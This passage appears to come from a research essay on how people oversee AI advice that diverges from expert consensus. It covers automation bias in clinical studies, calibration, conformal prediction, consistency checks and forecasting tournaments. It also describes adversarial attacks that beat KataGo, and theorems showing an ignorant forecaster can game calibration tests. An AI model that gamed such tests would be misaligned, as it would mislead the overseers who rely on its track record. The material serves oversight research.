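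The results depend heavily on the second person, who breaks the ties. Among people of middling accuracy, the method beat AI advice by 9.7 points when the tiebreaker was a high performer, but did 3.3 points worse than AI advice when the tiebreaker was a low performer. Between 20% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker, so a hospital could reserve its senior doctors for those. At least one person would agree with each final decision, which is relevant where the law requires human oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-stakes uses. The second doctor should not know what the AI recommended, because the recommendation would then act as advice.

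### Extreme errors in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors were much better at catching wrong advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They had to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, the task the AI Clinician was built for. The researchers, who included Matthieu Komorowski, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a nurse played by a team member. Each doctor assessed six patients and chose doses for each before seeing a recommendation. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

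Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% if we include requests for a senior opinion and assume the senior doctor would have said no. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The 83% and 29% rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, more than three times the figure from the ten datasets, although they include recommendations that the doctors agreed with anyway. Reviewers with that d′ and the best possible c could get about 78% of Berger and colleagues' disagreements right.

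However, the unsafe doses were extreme. The researchers invented all the recommendations, and one unsafe example was a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The study shows that doctors usually catch gross errors. It doesn't test whether they catch subtle ones, or whether they accept a correct recommendation that departs from normal practice. A doctor who stopped every dose far from their own would have scored well in this study, even though that rule would also block correct doses that differ that much.

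Festor and colleagues call this difficulty the "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on current care will sometimes recommend things doctors would not have done, perhaps without explanation, and some of those recommendations will be wrong. The researchers say doctors will need to judge how reasonable each recommendation is, but a correct divergence may be unreasonable by current standards.

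A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 5% were unsafe, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe doses at the same rates as before, they would stop about 42 unsafe doses and 276 safe ones per 1,000 recommendations. Only 13% of the interventions would prevent an unsafe dose. The other 87% would do little harm if the doctors' own doses were just as good, but could do a lot of harm if the AI's were better.

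Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Junior doctors asked for one much more often than senior doctors. In one scenario per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about an unsafe recommendation. Two junior doctors who had intended to stop the recommendation gave in.

The display included four kinds of explanation, such as the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe,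 but this difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations, because the study was too small to detect a rise of that size reliably. The doctors' usefulness ratings for each explanation did not match how much they had looked at it.

### Wrong suggestions in image reading

Radiologists were much easier to mislead in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and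 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Researchers call this tendency to favour a machine's suggestions automation bias. The study compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the mammograms unaided. Some of the gap could exist because the images with wrong suggestions were harder or because right suggestions improved the ratings. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make and that the radiologists knew no patient would be affected.

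In a smaller experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the result can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in practice. But it shows a problem with reviewing only disagreements. If a reader would have spotted a cancer alone but misses it because the AI did not flag it, the reader and the AI agree, so the case is never reviewed.

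When reviewers assess a case before seeing the AI's result, the result can't influence their initial judgment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German screening programme with 15,356 women in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A panel of the two readers and a programme director then discussed every case that either radiologist or the AI had flagged. The AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers found, and the radiologists caught all 13.

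By subtraction, 861 cases reached the panel only because the AI had flagged them. The panel, which could see the AI's result, recalled 149 of these women, and ten had cancer, so it accepted some correct divergences. The selective labels problem arises again because the other 712 women had no immediate follow-up tests, so we cannot tell from the study how many cancers the panel wrongly dismissed.

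### Ear specialists and their trainees

The ear image study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, provides more complete evidence because it has a reference answer for every disagreement. The clinicians usually switched to the AI's answer and were nearly always right when they did, but they were right in only 32% of the cases where they rejected it. The published totals also allow a comparison between the clinicians' results and those of always following the AI.

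| Clinicians | Disagreements | Adopted the AI's answer | Final answer correct | Correct if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 66% | 78% | 80–82% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84% | 89% | 87–90% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 80% | 79% | 89–93% |
| All | 499 | 79% | 83% | 87–90% |

The last column gives calculated ranges because the totals don't show how often the clinician and the AI were both wrong. Professors and senior residents did about as well as they would have by always following the AI. Junior residents did about 10 points worse than that. When junior residents rejected the AI's answer, they reached the right diagnosis only 17% of the time, compared with 42% for professors and 47% for senior residents.

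Together, the clinicians followed roughly 85% of the right advice and between a quarter and a third of the wrong advice. They told right advice from wrong far better than people did in the ten datasets, but the choice of images may have made this easy. Two otologists had labelled each image independently, and the researchers discarded any image on which the two disagreed. In the remaining images, the right diagnosis may have been obvious once someone suggested it. Advice that diverges from expert consensus is unlikely to be so easy to confirm.

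The clinicians gave their first diagnoses three months before they saw the AI's, so they might have changed some answers anyway. In 33 assessments, a clinician's first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, but their later one was wrong, a change the advice can hardly have caused. The residents may also have learned something during those three months. The AI was 95% accurate on these images, so there were few errors on which to test the clinicians' judgement.

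### Whether explanations help

Giving reviewers the AI's reasons might help them tell right advice from wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases. A control group had no AI. The other groups saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

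Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but the rates at which the radiologists followed the advice don't support this.

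| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (top diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as without it, so the reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept right ones. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. In an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, but this excluded the cases in which the AI's help mattered most.

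The ranked lists seem to have misled the radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. The estimates are rough because GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases, and its top-ranked diagnosis was wrong in only seven. On average, no group of radiologists matched the model working alone.

The ten datasets support the same conclusion. Four of them included a total of 16 versions with explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The independent tiebreaker was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Three of the comparisons in which it did worse used the hotel reviews, where the tiebreakers were little better than chance.

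### Why some reviewers follow too much and others too little

People in the ten datasets mostly ignored the AI when it contradicted them, while the radiologists reading mammograms often followed it when it was wrong. One likely reason is when they saw the advice. In most of the ten datasets, people had already given an answer, so following the AI meant changing their minds. The radiologists saw its suggestion while they were forming their opinion. Spitzer and colleagues cite similar research on diagnostic aids, in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards.

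The studies also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of timing. Asking doctors to commit themselves first preserves their independent judgement and so protects against confident errors, but if timing does matter this much, it also makes them more likely to reject a correct divergence. An independent second doctor avoids this dilemma, because nobody has to admit to a mistake.

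Expertise also affects how well reviewers resist bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports how readers rated brain scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern matches the mammography results.

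Experts may resist wrong advice because they hold firmer opinions, which can also lead them to reject correct advice. In the ear study, professors rejected the AI's advice more often than residents did, and most of their rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how well they told right advice from wrong. Experts' greater resistance to wrong advice therefore does not by itself show that they are better at judging the AI's advice.

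There is little evidence that training people about AI helps them judge its advice. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so part of the problem may be how people take advice from anyone.

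A system's usual accuracy also affects how readily people follow it, and to some extent it should. In the hotel review dataset, people who saw the AI's answer and its accuracy did 6 points better than the tiebreaker method, probably because they learned how much more accurate the AI was than they were. People don't always make this adjustment. Sánchez also reports a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little.

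As AI systems become more accurate, this adjustment undermines the review. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of its disagreements with doctors, and the doctors are as poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones as the people in the ten datasets. If accepting bad advice is as harmful as rejecting good advice, the doctors will do best by accepting nearly every recommendation, but they will then catch almost none of the AI's errors. To catch those errors without rejecting much good advice, they need evidence about the particular recommendation beyond their own first impression.

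## What confidence, consistency and track record reveal

An AI can supply some of that evidence by stating how confident it is in each recommendation. The usual standard for judging these statements is calibration, which means, for example, that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe it as a classical idea from forecasting about how to interpret a predicted probability when we see only whether the event happened.

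### Calibrated overall but overconfident in disagreements

In the earlier yes-or-no example, the AI is right in 90% of cases and the experts in 85%, and their errors are independent. Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence every time.

| Cases | Number | Stated confidence | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and experts agree | 780 | 90% | 765 (98%) |
| AI and experts disagree | 220 | 90% | 135 (61%) |
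| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 (90%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated over all cases, but it is right only 61% of the time when it disagrees with the experts. This can happen even if the AI has no particular flaw, because it states its confidence without knowing the experts' answer, and their disagreement is evidence that its own answer is wrong.

The overseer should measure the AI's calibration only on cases where it disagreed with the expert consensus. This means collecting past disagreements whose right answer is now known, grouping them by the AI's stated confidence and calculating how often the AI was right in each group. If it was right in 61% of the disagreements where it reported 90% confidence, the overseer should treat 90% confidence in the next disagreement as 61%. With 220 past disagreements in one group, the standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points. If the AI's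 confidence varied and the same cases were split evenly into ten groups, the standard error would be about 10 points in each.

Even good calibration on disagreements doesn't show that the AI can tell which of its recommendations are right. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of a place where it rains every second day. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Someone who forecasts 10% on the dry days and 90% on the wet ones is not, but their forecasts are far more useful. An AI that reported 61% confidence in every disagreement, and was right in 61% of them, would also be calibrated. It would not help the overseer choose which recommendations to follow, because its confidence would be no higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

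### Abstention

If the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, it can leave the decision to the experts when its confidence is low. Suppose it is more confident than usual in 110 of the 220 disagreements and right in 88 of those (80%). In the other 110, it is right in only 47 (43%) and the experts are right in the remaining 63. If the hospital follows the AI in the first group and the experts in the second, it makes the right decision in 88 + 63 = 151 disagreements, or 69%. Always following the AI would give 61%.

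A hospital can use past cases to choose the confidence threshold so that the AI's average error rate across the cases it answers stays below some limit. A threshold chosen on all patients may look safe because the AI and the experts agree about most of them, so the hospital should choose it using cases where they disagree. No threshold will remove errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

### Conformal prediction

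Conformal prediction gives a more formal guarantee. It produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, a hospital could use 999 past patients with known diagnoses to calibrate lists that include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time.

For each past patient, the hospital calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the AI gave the correct diagnosis. A high score means the AI did badly. The hospital sorts the scores and finds the 900th smallest, which might be 0.97. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.97 or less, which is every diagnosis the AI gives a probability of at least 3%.

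If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, the score of their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, and so of being on the list. In general, the method ensures that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the right answer, C(X) is the list for a patient with features X, and α is the error rate the hospital accepts. This holds however bad the AI is, because a bad AI simply produces longer lists.

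The 90% is an average over patients, so it may not hold for an unusual one. If the lists are right for only 20 of 50 patients with an unusual condition but for 880 of the other 950, they are still right for 90% of all 1,000 patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) warns that whole subgroups of patients could receive inaccurate predictions this way.

Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee that its list of diagnoses will include the correct one at least 90% of the time for each kind of patient. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this for populations in which no exact combination of features recurs, as when the features include precise measurements. A method with such a guarantee would have to put each possible diagnosis, however absurd, on every patient's list at least 90% of the time. The records contain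 nobody exactly like the present patient, so we cannot use them to rule out that such patients differ from everyone else.

Weaker guarantees are possible. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes several attempts to relax the per-patient requirement or to improve results for particular patients in practice. For an overseer, the most useful step is to calculate the scores from past disagreements only. The lists then contain the right answer in 90% of disagreements on average, although the rate could be much lower for rare kinds of disagreement. If a list includes both the AI's diagnosis and the experts', the method doesn't show which is right.

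### Contradictions that prove an error

All of these methods need past cases with known answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a test that doesn't. They ask a system several related questions whose right answers must satisfy some logical rule. If the rule says that inputs related by P must have right answers related by Q, they check whether

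P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …),

where f(x) is the system's answer to x. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a player has only one legal move, for example, making that move should not change the rating.

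| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Black made the move, Leela lowered that chance to 0%, because the move was a blunder. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues searched for bad positions instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many failures.

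Language models contradicted themselves much more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old, to forecast future events. The probabilities that an event would and would not happen should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. Rewording the question changed the answer by more than 20 points in 30.8% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 12.5% for GPT-4. Random variation between answers to an identical question accounted for less than a fifth of these large differences.

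Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 defendants and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but then granted it after they made the defendant's record worse. They also tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. When they paraphrased the fact that most influenced the model, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

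A hospital could run similar checks on the advice to admit the 68-year-old with chest symptoms. It could reword the notes, ask for the probability that there is no cardiac event, or add a risk factor and see whether the estimated risk falls. The questions have to specify what the hospital will do, because a 10% risk of death at home is compatible with a 4% risk on the ward. A contradiction would show that the AI's assessment of this patient is unreliable, which would be a good reason to order another test before acting on it. The advice to admit could still be right, since the error could be in the other answer.

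### What consistency says about accuracy

More consistent forecasters also tend to be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten consistency checks to a range of language models and compared the scores with the accuracy of the models' forecasts. They measured each contradiction by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. For example, if a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the US presidency, someone can bet against both and make money whoever wins.

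The best check was whether a model's probability that A and B both happen equaled its probability of A multiplied by its probability of B given A. Across the models, failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. A simpler check, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. These correlations come from only a few models, and they exist partly because better models tend to do better at everything.

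Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues got a similar result when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An overseer should therefore use checks that the developer did not train the system to pass.

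These measurements are from older models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, so the simplest checks will probably find fewer errors than they did in 2023. Harder checks may remain useful for longer. In 2023, the check on conditional probabilities found large failures in 58.8% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

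A system can be consistent and still be wrong. A model that forecasts 50% for everything passes several consistency checks. If a medical AI has learned from confounded records that a drug is harmful, it will advise against the drug however the doctor words the question. Consistency checks can expose a confident error, but passing them is only weak evidence that an AI is right to disagree with experts.

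### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A system can have an excellent record and still make gross errors with high confidence. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

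The adversary induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games even when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games.

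KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary succeeded again with a slightly different form of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the table, each defended version faces an adversary trained or adapted to beat it.

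| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attacks harder, since the adversaries won less often than against the undefended program, even when some of the defended versions searched more deeply. But none removed the weakness. Another new adversary beat the version trained over nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on that version. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

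These win rates come from games against opponents trying to find the AI's weak spots, which patients don't do, so they don't predict how often a medical AI will fail. But they do show that an AI with high average skill can have a weakness that goes unnoticed for years. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many professionals had used it to analyse games without anyone exploiting this weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. An overseer who looks only at disagreements is also selecting unusual cases, where such weaknesses are more likely to appear. In the Go games, human amateurs correctly saw the danger to the ring of stones despite KataGo's 99% confidence.

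### Why several models agreeing proves little

A second AI's agreement is weaker evidence that the first is right if the two tend to make the same mistakes. In the yes-or-no example, the AI is right in 61% of its disagreements with the experts. If a second model, also right 90% of the time, makes its errors independently and gives the same answer, the chance that they are right rises to 93%. If it instead repeats 98% of the first model's right answers and 80% of its mistakes, it is still about 90% accurate, but its agreement raises the chance only to 66%.

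Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote could not identify which model to believe.

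*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. As models improve, their agreement may therefore become less useful for detecting the errors that remain. Choosing models from different companies is not enough to prevent shared errors. One such pair, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

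Models can all agree and still be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Some of the reference answers may be mistaken, as in the physics benchmarks, but random guessing would almost never produce such agreement.

A second model is more useful when it disagrees with the first. In the example with overlapping errors, the chance that the first model is right falls from 61% to 14% if the second model agrees with the experts. An overseer can treat that disagreement as a strong warning but give little weight to agreement between the models. Voting also leaves out the models' reasons, which they would have to defend in a debate.

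### How long a track record has to be

More direct evidence comes from counting how often the AI has been right when it disagreed with the experts. On yes-or-no questions, an AI that is right in half of its disagreements is exactly as accurate as the experts. To show that it does better, the overseer needs enough resolved disagreements to rule out luck. If the AI is really right in a share *p* of them, the number needed is about

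n = [(1.645 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

This calculation uses the same 5% and 80% standards as the trial formula, but with 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only an advantage for the AI counts. It requires about 150 disagreements for an AI that is right 60% of the time, about 37 for one that is right 70% of the time, and about 620 for one that is right 55% of the time.

If the AI disagrees with the experts in 5% of cases, the overseer needs 3,000 cases to collect 150 disagreements, and every disagreement must have a known answer. The overseer would need 150 of each kind to judge separately whether the AI is right when it adds a treatment and when it withholds one. The overseer should exclude disagreements where neither side is right, because they favour neither side. After a major update to the model, the overseer has to start again unless they can run the new version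 on the old cases.

Rare errors take longer to rule out. An AI that has made no errors in 150 disagreements could still be wrong in 2% of them. To be 95% sure that its error rate is below 1%, the overseer would need to see about 300 right answers in a row. This makes a claim of 99% confidence in a disagreement very hard to verify from a track record.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is one of the few fields where many AI predictions that differ from those of experts get a clear score within months. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions without the AI systems seeing the professionals' forecasts. If an event happens, the head-to-head score is

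100 × ln(AI's probability / professionals' probability),

and if it doesn't happen, the score uses the probabilities they gave to that outcome. Identical forecasts score zero, so only disagreements count. Suppose the AI says 80% and the professionals say 60%. The AI gains 29 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it doesn't, so its forecast does better on average only if such events happen more than about 71% of the time.

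*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professionals, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more AI systems made the team worse, and all 274 together scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

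Other results put AI close to the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate benchmark to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional past accuracy. According to de Neufville, an AI system was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, on 20 August 2026. AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September.

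An average gap near zero gives an overseer no reason to prefer either side by default when they disagree, but the odds in a particular disagreement may still be uneven. In the spring tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. An overseer could next examine the questions where the two sides differed most, to see whether the AI tends to be right about some subjects and wrong about others. This takes several seasons, because each tournament has only about a hundred shared questions.

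### What an ignorant forecaster can pass

A good record could also come from gaming the test. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can achieve near-perfect calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster uses past forecasts and outcomes to choose each new forecast, partly at random, so that the forecast probabilities stay close to the observed frequencies.

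The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and uses only the forecasts and outcomes. If anyone who knows the true probabilities would pass the test with probability 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows only the test also has a strategy that passes with probability 1 − ε, whatever the outcomes are. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys many such results.

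The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If Nature had to announce the probabilities it would use, an ignorant forecaster could repeat them and pass the test. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, then implies that some randomised strategy does equally well without the announcement. Keeping the test secret does not help in theory, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

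This matters even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If a developer keeps adjusting a model after each round of results until it passes a calibration test, the model may do well on the test but predict individual cases poorly.

An overseer can sometimes avoid the conditions that make this possible. The ignorant strategy depends on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast. If patients' outcomes are independent, a hospital can collect all the AI's forecasts before revealing any outcomes. An ignorant forecaster must then commit to one set of forecasts, which cannot be calibrated both if every patient recovers and if none does. Sandroni's theorem also assumes that the test must pass a true expert under every conceivable pattern of events, so it does not apply if the overseer has good reason to rule some patterns out.

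A second forecaster helps even without those changes. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose a cross-calibration test, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If one forecaster repeatedly says 40% when another says 30%, at least one will fail, because the event cannot happen both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions. They prove that someone who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run. Anyone else tested alongside that person will fail, except under a set of true probabilities that is small in a technical sense.

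This is the same remedy as measuring calibration on disagreements, and it works even against a forecaster who is trying to pass. Both sides can still fail, because in practice neither the AI nor the doctors know the true probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, the AI is 90% sure of its answer, while experts who are 85% sure of theirs give the AI's answer a 15% chance. The AI is right 61% of the time, so both fail, and the best estimate of its chance of being right in the next disagreement is the 61% from their shared record.

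## Checking the reasons when the AI knows more than the overseer

An overseer who wants better odds than 61% for a particular patient has to examine the AI's reasons, often without knowing enough to reach the answer alone. AI safety researchers call methods for doing this "scalable oversight". They are mainly concerned with future systems that outperform their supervisors at most tasks, but a doctor has the same problem today when the AI knows the relevant research better.

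Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Few people could quickly name two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do, without trusting whoever suggested them or knowing how they were found. Medical advice can almost never be checked so cleanly, so researchers try to replace a judgement the overseer can't make with smaller ones the overseer can make.

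### Splitting the advice into claims

Suppose the AI's case for admitting the 68-year-old depends on four claims. The patient's troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, rose between two blood tests. About 10% of similar patients have a serious cardiac event within a month. Monitoring in hospital prevents many of the resulting deaths. For this patient, that benefit outweighs the risks and discomfort of a stay.

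A nurse can check the first claim in a minute. The second needs a study of similar patients, the third needs a trial, and the fourth depends partly on what the patient wants. The physician may accept every claim except the third. That narrows the disagreement, but the claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each of the four has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 81%.

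People also make mistakes when they check claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes checks that pass a false claim even when done correctly from checks that the person carries out incorrectly. If the first happens 10% of the time and the second 5%, a false claim gets through at most 15% of the time. A second, independent check would reduce this limit to about 2%, but checks by two doctors who learned the same mistake in medical school would not be independent.

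A list of true claims can still support bad advice if it omits something, such as an infection spreading on the ward. The method is also less reliable when the expert consensus is wrong, because people usually check medical claims against textbooks, guidelines and colleagues. Overseers checking this way would once have accepted the claim that hormone replacement therapy protects the heart and rejected an AI's denial of it. Splitting the advice still helps the overseer see which claim conflicts with the consensus and ask whether that consensus comes from trials or only from observational studies and habit.

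### Showing evidence or showing conclusions

In the clinical studies, explanations did little to help reviewers tell right advice from wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters which parts of the AI's reasoning people see. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, built an AI that checks the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and rates the sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common rating as its answer and the share of runs that gave this rating as its confidence.

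Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for majority votes among paid raters with no special training in fact-checking. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of raters. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

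| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and ratings | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |
| All of these plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations agreed with the AI more often when it was right and no more often when it was wrong. Their d′, the measure used for the ten datasets, rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Adding the reasoning and ratings made raters agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit.

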